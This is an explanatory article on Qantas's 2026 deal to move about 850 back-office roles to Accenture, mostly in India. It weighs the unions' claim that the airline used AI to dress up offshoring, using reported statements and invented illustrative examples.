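# The Qantas job cuts of November 2026 and the accusation of "AI washing"

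## What did Qantas announce in November 2026?

On 10 November 2026 the Australian airline Qantas announced that it would hand part of its head-office work to the consulting firm Accenture, a change that would affect about 850 jobs in Australia. Accenture will do most of that work from India. Qantas's chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, said the decision was partly due to how fast artificial intelligence is changing business. Unions, a Greens senator and an academic replied that Qantas was using AI to make ordinary offshoring look better, a practice known as "AI washing".

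Qantas is Australia's largest airline. According to its technology supplier Accelya, the group comprises Qantas Domestic, Qantas International, the low-cost carrier Jetstar and the loyalty business. Accenture advises large companies on technology and takes over office work from them, often running it from other countries. It had been cutting its own staff the year before. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Julie Sweet, expected an internal restructuring to save more than $1 billion. Accenture was "exiting people" it saw no viable way to retrain, though Sweet still expected total headcount to grow in 2026. The Australian Services Union (ASU) represents the Qantas office staff whose jobs are at risk.

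### The terms of the dispute

The jobs are in corporate services, or the back office, which covers functions such as finance, procurement, human resources and marketing. Such jobs can disappear in several ways, and the dispute over Qantas is largely about which is happening. Helen, an invented example, is an accounts clerk who checks and pays suppliers' invoices at an airline's head office in Sydney.

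Outsourcing means paying another company to do work that an employer's own staff used to do. If the airline hires a bookkeeping firm in Melbourne to process its invoices, it has outsourced Helen's job, and somebody in Australia still does the work. Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether to the employer's own staff there or to a contractor's. If the airline opens its own office in Bengaluru and employs a clerk there to do Helen's job, it has offshored the job without outsourcing it. Automation means having software or machines do tasks that people did, with or without AI. If the airline buys a program that reads each invoice, matches it to the purchase order and schedules the payment, nobody replaces Helen, though a colleague might check the invoices that the program can't match.

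Employers can combine these. Suppose a contractor in India takes over the invoices in 2027 and installs the software in 2029. Helen loses her job to both outsourcing and offshoring in 2027, and a worker in India loses theirs to the software two years later. If the airline told Helen that AI had replaced her, that would be false, even if it had signed the contract expecting the contractor to install the software.

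Under Australian law, a redundancy occurs when a worker loses their job because the employer no longer needs anyone to do it or becomes insolvent. Redeployment means moving a worker whose job is ending into another job with the same employer or corporate group. If the airline gives Helen a job in its budget subsidiary, her old job ends but she stays employed.

In this dispute, "AI washing" means attributing job cuts to AI when the main cause is cost-cutting or offshoring. The main cause can be difficult to determine, because a company can have real plans for AI and still be fairly accused of AI washing.

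### The statement and the email

Qantas published a statement on the Tuesday morning, and Hudson emailed staff the same day. Qantas had by then signed with Accenture. Three months earlier, when the press first reported the plan under the name Project iQ, Qantas had described its talks with Accenture as early-stage and said it had made no decisions, according to Australian Aviation's *Qantas moves to quell offshoring speculation*.

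Qantas called the deal a multi-year partnership to modernise its back-end systems, processes and data. Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026) reported that the company expected around 850 corporate jobs to be affected, or about 3% of the group's 28,000 staff in Australia. The 28,000 includes the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, so the share of office staff affected must be well above 3%. Flight attendants and pilots are unlikely to be affected, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026).

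The changes will come over several years, starting with finance, procurement, marketing and "people", Qantas's name for human resources. Australian Aviation's *Qantas HQ to outsource 850 jobs to Accenture* (2026), which drew on an internal memo, placed all 850 jobs at the head office in Mascot, Sydney. But Angus McFarland, the ASU's New South Wales secretary, said the union believed most of them were there.

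Hudson wrote that "some of the services in these areas" would move to Accenture, "delivered mostly by its teams in India and some in Australia", in extracts printed in Times of Oman's *Qantas Airways to outsource 850 head-office jobs to Accenture* (2026). Accenture would therefore take over some of the services in each function and deliver most of those from India. Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026) went further than Hudson did, claiming that Accenture's Indian teams would deliver most of Qantas's back-office functions.

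The services will first move to Accenture and then "in time be transformed further with automation and AI", according to the Qantas statement quoted in Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026). Qantas gave a date for the first wave of changes but not for the later transformation. Hudson nevertheless emphasised AI in her explanation to staff, along with the burden of running more than 1,000 old software applications that the airline still depends on.

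She also apologised in her email "for the uncertainty it brings", and said in the public statement that the decision did not reflect on the affected employees' contribution or commitment. Qantas promised to consult them and their unions before settling individual outcomes, which Hudson expected to take place over the coming months. It also promised to redeploy staff "into other roles across the group where possible", including new roles in Australia, and to provide reskilling, retraining and "ongoing support and care".

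"Where possible" is a loose commitment, and Qantas did not say how many people it expected to redeploy, as Novaknown points out. The airline says it will hire thousands more people in Australia. But when its spokesperson discussed such hiring in August, the examples were pilots, cabin crew and engineers, and few procurement officers can retrain as pilots or aircraft engineers. A Qantas technology hub in Adelaide, with more than 400 roles according to Information Age, looks closer to office work, but it is more than 1,000 kilometres from Mascot. Redeployment will probably save some careers, but Qantas published nothing that allows an estimate of how many.

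### What Qantas had settled and what it had not

Qantas had signed the contract, accepted that the work would be done mainly in India, and picked the functions that would go first.

It was not yet clear how many people would lose their jobs. "About 850 roles affected" counts positions. Accenture's staff in India or Australia may take over the work, and in some cases perhaps nobody will, since Qantas wanted to "simplify" parts of the corporate function and "reduce duplication", according to the memo. The person in the position may move to another job in the group, accept a redundancy, or have already resigned for other reasons, as a few people are bound to do over several years. Forced departures will therefore probably number fewer than 850, though Qantas could not have known in November how many fewer.

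The figure also can't be used to work out how many jobs India will gain. Makhana Mornings' *Qantas–Accenture partnership puts India at centre of corporate service delivery* (2026) tells its Indian readers that neither company has announced a one-for-one transfer or a number of new Indian positions, and that Accenture may reorganise the work across several places or automate parts of it.

Some early reports overstated what Qantas had announced. The news agency AAP, in The Queenslander's *Qantas to slash hundreds of jobs, send roles overseas* (2026), rounded up from 850 and wrote that Qantas planned to "axe nearly 1000 jobs", partly through "mass redundancies". The same article noted further down that individual outcomes were undecided. Large redundancies may well follow, but they were still only a prediction on 10 November.

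Qantas's word "affected" understates what it seems to have meant. The word could cover a role whose holder gets new software and a new manager but keeps the job. Australian Aviation, however, understood Qantas to be telling staff that it intended to remove 850 local jobs from its headquarters, and Qantas would have had little reason to offer those staff redeployment if it expected them to stay where they were. The fairest description is that Qantas plans to remove about 850 positions from its Australian offices over several years, and had not yet worked out what would happen to the people in them.

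Reports also differ on whether the first changes will be complete by mid-2027 or only begin then. Xinhua, which follows the statement closely, and the Times of Oman both say the first changes will be in place by then. The AFP report in Gulf News, *Qantas to cut 850 jobs* (2026), and the IANS report in Prokerala, *Qantas to cut 850 jobs, shift roles to India* (2026), say the cuts will begin then. For finance staff, the first reading means that Qantas will consult, decide and hand over the work in less than eight months, while the second means that the cuts will only start after that. The first reading is better supported, since it also matches Information Age's account, in which the first wave hits the four functions "by the middle of next year".

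### What Qantas did not disclose

Several of the facts that would help an outsider judge the deal were missing from the announcement:

- **The value of the contract.** Without it nobody outside the two companies can compare what Qantas will pay Accenture with what it now spends on the same work.
- **The savings Qantas expects.** Hudson wrote of "becoming more efficient" and attached no sum to it.
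- **The size of Accenture's own contribution.** Accenture is to make an upfront investment in Qantas's data platforms, of an amount that neither company has given.
- **The division of staff between India and Australia.** "Mostly" could mean 55% of the transferred work or 95%.
- **The split between roles moved and roles automated.** Any figure for the number of Qantas jobs lost to AI is guesswork until Qantas provides one.

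Novaknown and Makhana Mornings, both small sites, drew attention to these gaps. An omission is harder to verify than a quotation, but AFP and the ASU, which are better placed to know, support part of the list. AFP wrote that an "unspecified number" of roles would go to teams in India. After the announcement, the ASU, whose members received the email, asked Qantas for the number and types of jobs affected, the roles that would remain in Australia and the retraining on offer.

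Qantas has not published a breakdown of how many of the 850 jobs would move to Accenture's staff and how many would be replaced by software. This matters most for the accusation of AI washing, because the same cuts can appear in one headline as an "AI overhaul" and in another as outsourcing, and neither description can be ruled out. If Qantas had said, for example, that 700 roles would move to Accenture and software would absorb the other 150, the two sides could at least argue over the same numbers.

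The length of the contract is unclear. Qantas called it "multi-year", and Xinhua, IANS and Makhana Mornings all repeat the phrase without giving a number. The site AI Weekly, to which Novaknown links for its account of the undisclosed terms, described a "seven-year" outsourcing deal, though Novaknown itself wrote only "multi-year". Maguire (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex in August, gives seven years as the term of a different deal, a A$700 million joint venture between Accenture and the telecommunications company Telstra, in an article that also discusses Qantas's talks with Accenture. AI Weekly may have confused the two deals, or it may have had information the other outlets lacked. Neither Qantas nor Accenture has publicly given the figure, so the length of the contract is also best treated as undisclosed.

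## What had Qantas told its staff before the announcement?

In the year before the announcement, Qantas told its staff several times that AI would change how they worked, but it did not publicly tell them that their jobs might go to India. When newspapers reported in August 2026 that up to 1,000 jobs might move there, Qantas replied that it had made no decisions. The ASU says Qantas had also assured the union that the airline had no plan to offshore any jobs. Qantas reportedly denies giving that assurance. By August, Qantas and the union had been arguing about head-office jobs for six months.

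### The restructure of December 2025

In early December 2025 Hudson emailed staff to announce a smaller leadership team. Braddish reported in *Qantas job losses confirmed as airline reshuffles leadership team* that the chief data and information officer and the head of inflight experience were leaving, and that Hudson would not replace the chief customer officer. Rachel Yangoyan, who had run the regional airline QantasLink, took a new post as chief technology, AI and transformation officer. iTnews' *Qantas changes its tech leadership* described the job as covering the group's IT, its AI strategy and its "enterprise technology-driven transformation programs". Qantas was also recruiting a chief AI officer to put AI into use across the group.

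Hudson told staff that the reasons for the changes were the more than 200 new aircraft due over the next decade and "significant investment in technology and AI ahead". The quotation comes from travelBulletin's *Big restructure at Qantas as airline appoints first AI boss*, which took it from the Australian Financial Review (AFR).

A rumour had spread from the website The Aussie Corporate that up to 400 executives would lose their jobs before Christmas. Qantas said the true number was significantly lower but gave no figure of its own, according to Micallef in *Qantas confirms major executive shake-up as hundreds of jobs face the chop*.

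The email did warn office staff that more was coming. The new leaders would review their teams so that Qantas was "structured as efficiently as possible in corporate head office roles". Antrobus and Kirk quoted this passage two months later in *Up to 50 job cuts expected in Qantas head office*.

Hudson sounded more reassuring in January, when she told The Australian for its annual survey of chief executives that "AI isn't going to replace most jobs needed to operate an airline" (Nelson, 2026, *Qantas to embrace AI in 2026, says Hudson*). Her remark could reassure pilots more than human resources staff, because an airline can fly without its own staff handling recruitment paperwork, and she also listed "HR functions" among the areas where AI offered enormous opportunities.

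### Thirty head-office jobs in February 2026

On 18 February Qantas told the ASU that it was removing 30 roles at Mascot, in areas including freight, crew support, finance and airport services. It presented the cuts as part of simplifying its management after the December restructure.

Angus McFarland of the ASU gave a different explanation in The Sydney Morning Herald's *Qantas and Union at Loggerheads Over Job Security in AI Era* (2026). He said members had been "told effectively that their job had been replaced by AI" and had four weeks to find another. He threatened to lodge a dispute with the Fair Work Commission, Australia's industrial tribunal, unless Qantas backed away from the cuts and began genuine consultation. Qantas denied that AI was the cause but did not dispute that other technology had played a part.

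Neither side offered much proof. When the newspaper asked which AI tools had replaced the 30 people, the union would not say. McFarland's "effectively" suggests that he was summarising what managers had said, and an employee who heard about "new systems" could easily think AI was taking the job. The mix of roles fits a management reshuffle better than replacement by software, since few tools could take over work in both freight and finance. Qantas's account therefore looks somewhat more likely, though its denial covered only AI, not other kinds of automation.

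*Qantas denies replacing head office jobs with AI* (Croft, 2026) reports that Qantas and the union met on Monday 23 February to discuss redundancy payments and other jobs for the 30. The union also asked whether more rounds of cuts would follow, and Qantas answered that no further jobs should go as part of the restructure announced in December. That answer covered only the December restructure, so Qantas could start a separate programme without contradicting itself, though a worried employee might have taken it to mean that the cuts were over.

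It is not clear how many head-office jobs went in this period. Antrobus and Kirk reported that at least 50 could go, though the headline read "up to 50". In May the ASU's assistant national secretary, Scott Cowen, said that Qantas had "already removed 400 head office roles this year". He gave no source for the figure, which matches the December rumour that Qantas had rejected. He may have been counting people who resigned or whose contracts ended, or he may have repeated the rumour. The 30 roles are the only figure from these months that Qantas and the union agreed on.

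Three days after the meeting, Qantas published its half-year results, and Hudson said the airline was on track to create 8,500 Australian jobs by 2030, including 3,500 for cabin crew and more than 1,000 for pilots (Paddle Your Own Kanoo, 2026). Cabin crew and pilots therefore made up more than half of the promised jobs. Hudson added that "the mix of those employees might change as technology rolls out", according to Capital Brief's *‘We are growing’*, which noted that the corporate teams might be exposed. Qantas can cut 850 office jobs and still keep this promise if it hires enough cabin crew.

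Nelson (2026) reported in *‘Greedy’ Qantas slammed for bumper profits amid layoffs* that Cowen accused Qantas of announcing redundancies alongside a half-year profit of $1.46 billion and of having a "documented history of outsourcing and offshoring Australian jobs". As an example, he cited the 2025 decision to outsource freight operations at Western Sydney Airport. He also warned Qantas against replacing head-office staff with AI before it had tested the technology and consulted workers.

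### How the two sides changed places

By November, Qantas and the union had nearly swapped positions on AI. In February, the union blamed AI for the loss of 30 jobs, and Qantas said AI had nothing to do with it. In November, Hudson cited the speed of AI when explaining a change that would affect 850 jobs. According to The New Daily, the union accused Qantas of using AI as an excuse to send work to India.

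Each side had something to gain from its explanation on both occasions. In February the union had just finished pay negotiations in which, McFarland said, Qantas had refused to protect its members from losing their jobs to AI. If AI had replaced 30 people within weeks of the new agreement in January, the union had been right to ask for protection and would have a stronger case for asking again. The claim also made a small round of redundancies more newsworthy. For Qantas, calling the cuts a management restructure made them sound temporary. It had good reason not to tell the rest of its office staff that software had started to replace their colleagues, especially in the week before Hudson was due to talk about hiring.

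The larger cut in November changed these incentives. Qantas had illegally outsourced its ground staff in 2020, so sending hundreds of jobs to a cheaper country was awkward to defend. It could instead cite AI, which seemed to be a cause outside the company and which it could present to investors as progress. The union had a stronger bargaining position if it focused on offshoring to India, because Qantas can choose to keep a job in Sydney. If the union accepted that AI had made the job unnecessary, it would have little left to bargain over except the payout. The ASU also believed that it had received an assurance in August about offshoring.

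The reversal is a reason to give little weight to what either side said about AI unless other evidence supports it, but it doesn't show that either side was insincere. The 30 jobs and the 850 are different jobs and could have different causes. The reversal was also incomplete. Cowen had complained about offshoring as well as AI in February, and in November he still said that AI was "having a huge impact on workers across the country". The New Daily reported that the union objected partly because Qantas had not invested in the technology locally.

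### What Hudson said about AI and headcount in May

Hudson's clearest statement on AI before the Accenture deal came in early May at the Macquarie Australia Conference, where executives speak to investors. She said she did not "put limits" on how Qantas was thinking about AI, and that it was wrong "to only think about the value that AI can give" in terms of "headcount reduction". People Matters' *Qantas in talks with Accenture* quoted the remark at length when it resurfaced in August.

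By saying "only", Hudson told investors that AI could do more than cut jobs, but she did not tell them that it would not cut jobs. The Australian's *Qantas Unveils Major AI Plan to Boost Revenue* (2026) described her as "refusing to rule out further job losses". An employee who saw just the line about headcount might have been more hopeful than the speech justified.

Hudson's main example was a punctuality tool, unrelated to the back office, that three people had built in four weeks. It combines flight schedules with maintenance records, staff rosters, weather patterns and information on connecting passengers to predict each day how punctual the airline will be, and the operations centre and airport teams act on the prediction. According to *Union demands answers on Qantas AI plans* (Nelson, 2026), Hudson said that punctuality had improved by three to four points since the tool came into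 use. She did not present it as a way to replace anyone, and if her figures are right, it was a real use of AI with a measurable benefit.

Cowen responded with a letter to Hudson, writing that AI at Qantas was "not speculative" but "an active program of major workforce change". He asked for an urgent meeting about the airline's current and planned uses of AI. In an accompanying statement, he said he did not want the technology to become "a high-tech smokescreen for further job slashing". The union was making a version of the AI-washing accusation six months before the Accenture announcement, and in the same week it argued that AI was a genuine threat to jobs. Both complaints can be true, since a company can use AI to replace some jobs and use talk of AI to excuse cutting others.

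Cowen also objected that members were learning about the future of their jobs from media reports of an investor conference. Three months later, members learned about Project iQ from the newspapers.

### The Project iQ reports

News that Qantas might outsource jobs to India broke at the start of August. The AFR reported that the airline was in "advanced discussions" to move up to 1,000 marketing, finance, human resources and other back-office jobs there. Australian Aviation credits the story to The Australian, while Information Age credits the AFR.

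Newell wrote in *Hundreds of Qantas jobs bound for India as outsourcing talks begin* that Yangoyan was launching Project iQ to cut costs and bring more AI into the airline, and that Qantas was understood to have identified roles that might suit outsourcing. So the press described the project from the start as a plan both to save money and to use more AI. IANS (2026), citing an analysis by The Australia Today, also described it as part of a programme of "cost-cutting" and AI-led change.

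Qantas sent much the same reply to several outlets. A spokesperson said the airline, "like all organisations", was looking for ways to speed up its use of technology and AI, and had been "exploring partnerships that have the capability to support us". The spokesperson described its talks with Accenture as "early-stage" and said "no formal agreement is in place and no decisions have been made". The rest of the reply was about hiring in Australia.

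The reply does not mention India or offshoring, and it does not address the figure of 1,000. Information Age reported that Qantas had "denied job losses are on the cards", but the statement it printed contains no such denial. Qantas had said that it had not decided anything, which a reader could easily mistake for saying that nothing would happen.

"Early-stage" is harder to accept than "no decisions". About 14 weeks after this reply, Qantas had signed the contract and chosen the first four functions to move. Work on that scale usually takes months to prepare, so the AFR's "advanced discussions" was probably closer to the truth, though Qantas may have negotiated quickly.

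### The disputed assurance

The ASU says Qantas told the union more than it told the press. The wording has changed over time, and some versions are much better sourced than others.

| When | Who | Words | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Qantas, to the press | "no formal agreement is in place and no decisions have been made" | Australian Aviation, Information Age, People Matters |
| August | Cowen | "Qantas has informed that there is no plan to offshore any Australian jobs" | Australian Aviation, Information Age, Newell |
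| November | Cowen | "Qantas told us directly there was no plan to offshore any jobs" | Information Age |
| November | Cowen | "there was no plan for 1,000 jobs to be offshored" | Novaknown |
| November | Qantas | "never given assurances to the union that some jobs wouldn't move offshore" | Novaknown, citing Aviation A2Z |

Cowen's August statement is the best evidence that Qantas said something of the kind. Several outlets reported it in nearly the same words, and he made it months before the deal, when he had no broken promise to complain about. But it is the union's account of what Qantas said, and in the published quotations Cowen did not name who gave the assurance or say whether it was in writing. An email or meeting note would do much to settle the matter.

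Cowen's first November version agrees with the August one, and Australian Aviation's *‘Keep your word’* (2026) confirms that the union was demanding that Qantas "keep its commitment". The version about 1,000 jobs is narrower. If Qantas told the union only that it had no plan to offshore 1,000 jobs, moving 850 does not contradict that. The airline would have been disputing the number without ruling out cuts, much as it did with the 400 in December. Novaknown does not say where Cowen made this remark, so it deserves less weight than the other two, but it weakens the union's case if he made it.

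Qantas's denial has the weakest sourcing. Novaknown took it from Aviation A2Z, an aviation news site, not from a document published by Qantas. It is plausible because it is as carefully limited as the airline's August reply. Qantas denies having promised that no jobs would move, but does not deny having told the union in August that there was no plan to move them.

That distinction means "no plan", "no decision" and "no assurance" can all be true. Suppose a landlord is talking to a possible buyer when a tenant asks about the future of the building, and the landlord says there is no plan to sell. Three months later he sells it and points out that he had not decided when the tenant asked and had never promised to keep it. Each statement is defensible, but the tenant would still feel misled, with some justice, because people who ask that question want to know whether they should start looking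 for another home.

In Qantas's case, "no decision" is the easiest of the three to believe, since it requires only that nobody with the authority to approve the deal had yet done so. "No plan" is true only if a plan means an approved plan. Project iQ had a name, an executive in charge and, if Newell's information was right, a set of roles under consideration, and most people would call that a plan. "No assurance" is true if a description of the present is not a promise about the future. Cowen treated the description as a promise in the same August statement, calling it a "commitment" and warning of "a deep breach of trust" if it proved worthless. That was sensible bargaining, because it gave Qantas more to lose by changing its mind, but he went beyond the words he said he had been given.

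The union also knew that a proposal existed. Cowen said in August that nobody disputed that Qantas was considering one from Accenture. He still took "no plan" to be good news, so he too must have thought that a company could consider offshoring without planning it.

Most likely, someone at Qantas told the union that there was no plan, meaning that nobody had approved one, and the union publicly presented this as a commitment. Qantas did not correct the union in its replies to the press in August. If it thought Cowen had misquoted it, it should have said so then, when staff could still have used the information to look for other work or press for better terms. Its silence fits the union's version better than its own. However, Qantas chose weaker words for its press statement than "no plan to offshore any Australian jobs", which suggests that it was unwilling to stand behind that wording. Qantas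 probably did not break a promise, but it does seem to have let its staff believe it had made one.

In November, Cowen asked Qantas to explain what had changed since August. In her email to staff, Hudson attributed the change to the pace of AI, which she called "unprecedented". She had used the same word to describe AI's opportunities in January, seven months before Qantas said it had made no decisions.

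## How is the Accenture deal meant to work, and where does AI come in?

Accenture is to take over the office work first and automate it later, but most of the reasons Qantas has given for the deal are about technology. Those reasons are a better explanation for hiring a technology firm than for moving accounts work out of Sydney.

### Qantas's reasons

Qantas's best argument concerns its old software. Hudson told staff that the airline's 1,000-plus legacy applications "were not designed to work together and have become increasingly complex to maintain", as Prokerala quoted her. If a purchasing system can't exchange data with a payments system, somebody has to copy figures between them, and two departments can end up with different totals for the same supplier. The problem also limits what AI can do, because a model with access to a supplier's bills but not the contract or delivery records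 can't be used to find out why the bills have risen. In her email, quoted in Times of Oman, Hudson called modernising the systems and connecting their data "the critical next step".

The airline says it already spends more than A$1 billion a year on technology. Replacing or connecting 1,000 applications while the planes keep flying takes many specialists, and Hudson said of data and AI skills that "we cannot hire at the pace this work needs", according to Novaknown. Accenture has people with those skills and, according to EconoTimes' *Qantas Group Says Accenture Deal Will Affect About 850 Roles* (2026), will also invest its own money upfront to speed up work on Qantas's data platforms. Hudson added that Accenture had done the same work for "other airlines", so Qantas should not have to pay it to learn the business.

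A year earlier, in remarks that Fortune reported, Julie Sweet of Accenture described companies struggling with "fragmented processes and siloed organizations". She said the returns on AI had been "underwhelming for many" and that clients were coming to Accenture for that reason. Accenture sells this kind of help, but her description matches Hudson's account of Qantas. If both are right, a company has to fix its systems before it can get much from AI, and a firm that has done that work before will do it faster.

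There is also a case for giving one contractor both the systems and the office work. Hudson said the partnership meant "fundamentally redesigning" how the work behind the airline gets done. If Accenture both pays the invoices and rebuilds the software, it will see where the process breaks down and can't blame another supplier. For decades, Qantas instead relied on IBM, Telstra and Fujitsu for much of its basic computing, from hosting to staff computers. In iTnews' *Qantas calls time on IBM, Fujitsu in tech modernisation*, the airline said it now wanted partners with "depth over breadth". The Accenture deal still seems broad, since it covers data platforms, finance, procurement, human resources and marketing.

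### Buying skills and moving jobs

A shortage of data specialists is a good reason to hire Accenture's, but it doesn't justify moving the job of Helen, the invented accounts clerk in Sydney. Qantas already employs people who can check invoices and has not said it struggles to find more. Novaknown makes the same objection about the procurement desk.

The legacy applications don't explain the move either. Accenture could rebuild the systems while Helen kept using them from Mascot. Moving her work first might make the job harder, because a new team in India would have to learn the old systems and Helen's workarounds shortly before those systems changed. The A$1 billion a year has no bearing on where an accounts clerk should work, though it suggests that Qantas takes technology seriously.

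Some of the other reasons do apply to office work. Hudson's aim of "becoming more efficient" applies because the same work costs less in India. Accenture's experience with other airlines is also relevant if it includes running their accounts as well as their data. The internal memo seen by Australian Aviation mentioned reducing duplication, which is a reason to merge teams, but Qantas could merge two payment teams and keep the work in Sydney.

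Accenture's upfront investment may explain why the deal covers both technology and back-office work. A contractor that spends money on a client's data platforms in the first year expects to earn it back from fees in later years, and Accenture may plan to do that through the fees for running finance and procurement. If so, Qantas is paying for part of its technology programme by handing over its back office. That would be a reasonable commercial motive for including Helen's job in the deal, but Qantas has not given it publicly, and nobody outside the two companies can check it without seeing the contract.

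### The Adelaide centre

Hudson's remark about hiring contrasts with what Qantas was saying a year earlier. In November 2025 it announced a Product Innovation Centre in Adelaide, which it expected to house more than 420 technology roles within three years. Qantas promised to bring "critical innovation capability in-house" in the announcement, which is reproduced in 50SkyShades' *Qantas Invests in Adelaide as Home for New Innovation Centre*. Hudson said Adelaide offered universities, a technology community and "the ability to scale our in-house capability". Qantas planned to recruit graduates through Adelaide University, and the South Australian government was supporting the project.

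The two positions are compatible. Around 420 roles over three years is about 140 a year, which may be too few for an airline that also wants to overhaul 1,000 applications. The centre also missed its original March 2026 opening. In August, a Qantas spokesperson told the trade publication HR Leader that it would open "next month". Qantas did not give a reason for the delay. Slow recruitment could explain it, which would support Hudson, but so could building work.

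The centre's staff will also do different work from the people at risk in Mascot. According to iTnews' *Qantas builds digital and AI centre in Adelaide*, it will employ product managers, designers, software engineers and data and AI specialists to change "how customers interact with Qantas". Their projects include the app, check-in, baggage tracking and AI tools for travel disruptions. So Qantas is hiring its own staff in Australia to work on the technology passengers see, while paying a contractor to run office work. That division is sensible if the airline expects to win customers with a better app but not with a better accounts department. It also suggests Qantas was willing to build an AI workforce in Australia for work it considered important enough.

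### One invoice, from Sydney to India

Neither Qantas nor Accenture has published a plan for the handover, but outsourcing contracts of this kind usually follow a similar course, which a hypothetical invoice can illustrate.

Suppose a laundry in Brisbane cleans blankets for the airline. The order is for 1,900 blankets at A$2.20 each, or A$4,180, but the laundry bills for 2,000, or A$4,400. Helen knows that when flights run late, the airport manager phones the laundry to add a bag of 100 and never updates the order. She calls him, he confirms it, and she pays the bill.

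The contractor's analysts first list every task the accounts team does, how often it comes up, how long it takes, which systems it needs and who approves it. They record Helen's handling of the laundry bill as "resolve quantity mismatch, 12 minutes". Her phone call may not appear, because she doesn't think of it as a step. The two companies use the list to decide which tasks will move to the contractor and which will stay with the airline, such as, perhaps, approving large payments.

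Next the contractor's staff have to learn the work. Ravi, a clerk in Bengaluru, watches Helen's screen for a few weeks and writes instructions. Then he processes the invoices while she checks them. If Helen leaves early, nobody in Bengaluru will know about the extra blankets. People training their replacements often leave as soon as they find another job, so employers commonly offer a bonus to those who stay until the end.

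The contractor also wants to standardise the process. Perhaps the main airline and its budget subsidiary have different rules for paying suppliers, and the contractor would like a single set. Under the new rules, Ravi pays any invoice within 2% of the order and sends the others back. The laundry's bill is about 5% over, so he returns it. The laundry complains to the airport manager, who reluctantly starts entering the extra bags in the ordering system. The airline has lost a convenient informal arrangement, but it now has a record that software can check. Some companies standardise before they move the work. Others move it first and clean it up afterwards, which is quicker but leaves the new team with the old inconsistencies.

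Once the service is running from India, the airline manages it through targets. The contract might require Ravi's team to process 98% of invoices within five days, and a few people in Sydney watch the figures and deal with suppliers who haven't been paid. Ravi's team processes the laundry bill, which now matches its order, in two days.

Automation comes last. Software reads the invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, and schedules the payment. Ravi sees only the bills that don't match. AI can handle some of those by finding an email in which the airport manager mentions the extra bag and proposing a payment for Ravi to approve. One clerk might then do the work that five did before.

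Qantas could map, standardise and automate Helen's work in Mascot without sending it to India. She would then either lose her job to software or keep it and handle the difficult bills. Contractors can reasonably reply that they have already built the software for other clients and can install it more cheaply than an airline that has to develop its own. They also don't have to rely for years on employees who know the project will end their jobs.

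However, moving the work can weaken the case for automating it. Suppose a clerk costs A$100,000 a year in Sydney and A$30,000 in Bengaluru, and software to replace one clerk costs A$60,000. The software would save money in Sydney but not in Bengaluru. Its price will probably fall, and a contractor can spread the cost across many clients, so moving the work may only delay automation. Even so, a company that mainly wanted to automate quickly would have a reason not to send the work somewhere cheaper first.

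Qantas has chosen to offshore jobs first and automate them later. According to Novaknown, the Australian Financial Review's Chanticleer column said this two-step approach was "becoming a common sight in corporate Australia".

### Who keeps the gains from automation

When software eventually does the work of half the clerks, somebody saves money. Who that is depends on how the airline pays the contractor.

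In an invented example, a contractor uses 20 clerks to process 100,000 invoices a year for an airline. The clerks cost it A$600,000 and it charges A$800,000, for a profit of A$200,000. It then buys software for A$100,000 a year and needs only ten clerks, so its costs fall to A$400,000. The pattern holds for other figures.

| How the airline pays | Airline's yearly bill after automation | Contractor's yearly profit after automation |
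|---|---|---|
| Per worker, at A$40,000 each | A$400,000 | Nothing |
| Per transaction, at A$8 an invoice | A$800,000 | A$400,000 |
| By outcome: a fixed fee for paying suppliers on time, with cost savings split equally | A$700,000 | A$300,000 |

In this example, a contractor that charges per worker loses all its profit by automating, so it will put off buying the software unless the contract forces it to. If it charges per invoice, it will want to automate as fast as it can, but the airline gains nothing unless the price per invoice also falls. If the airline pays by outcome, both companies gain, though they may argue about how to measure the outcome and who deserves credit for it.

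A consulting firm that bills by the hour loses income whenever software saves an hour, so consulting firms have reason to change how they charge. Lorica (2026), in *Why One Consulting Giant Increased Graduate Hiring Tenfold*, interviewed Ted Levine of Capgemini, a rival of Accenture, about the industry's shift away from billable hours. Capgemini had increased its university hiring in the United States tenfold, so at least one large consultancy that sells AI still expects to need plenty of people.

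Many contracts mix these methods, and some fix a price cut for every year in advance. The client then gets its savings whether or not the software works, and the contractor has to find a way to deliver them. If Qantas has such a clause, it may not care much whether Accenture meets the lower price by using AI or by giving fewer clerks more work. If Qantas pays per worker and has no such clause, the promised automation could take a long time to arrive.

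Qantas's terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell which of these applies. International Business Times' *Qantas to Cut 850 Corporate Jobs and Move Roles Offshore* (2026) attributes a seven-year term to Qantas itself, which makes AI Weekly's report of the same length more believable. If that is right, the pricing matters a great deal, because AI will improve a lot before 2033 and a price per invoice that looked fair in 2026 could become very generous to Accenture.

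### What "in time" commits Qantas to

Qantas said in its statement that the services moving to Accenture will "in time be transformed further with automation and AI". The plain reading is that people in India will take over the work first and AI will come later.

The wording commits Qantas to very little. "In time" sets no date and "transformed" sets no amount, so the statement would hold even if Accenture automated only a tenth of the invoices, in 2032. "Automation and AI" is also vague, because it would cover the ordinary invoice-matching software that companies have had for many years.

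The word "further" helps Qantas most because it implies that the move to Accenture is already a transformation, and it allows for the possibility that Accenture will bring some software from the start. Some of the 850 positions could then disappear at the handover without anyone in India taking them over. A few probably would, but Qantas has not claimed this.

News reports relayed the sentence differently. Xinhua wrote that automation and AI would change the services "over time", and Information Age wrote "eventually". EconoTimes was more cautious than Qantas and reported only that AI "may" change the work. International Business Times quoted the phrase about automation and AI but left out "in time", so its readers could easily think the AI would arrive together with the move. It matters that the move comes before the AI, because Uri Gal of the University of Sydney bases an objection on that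 order. *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) reports that he asked why the work should go to other employees first if AI is making the jobs redundant.

### Could AI do the work already?

In November 2026, AI could probably do many of the tasks but few of the whole jobs, which might be why Qantas put AI second.

Senior work in the four functions is the hardest to hand to software. A procurement manager has to decide which supplier to trust, and a marketing manager has to choose between two campaigns. No order or delivery record shows which choice is right, so a person would still have to judge whether the AI had chosen well.

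A clerk's work is easier to check. Paying the laundry's bill takes Helen 12 minutes, and the order shows what the amount should have been. Each payment is simple, but she has to get thousands of them right, in systems that don't share data, and a mistake sends money to the wrong account.

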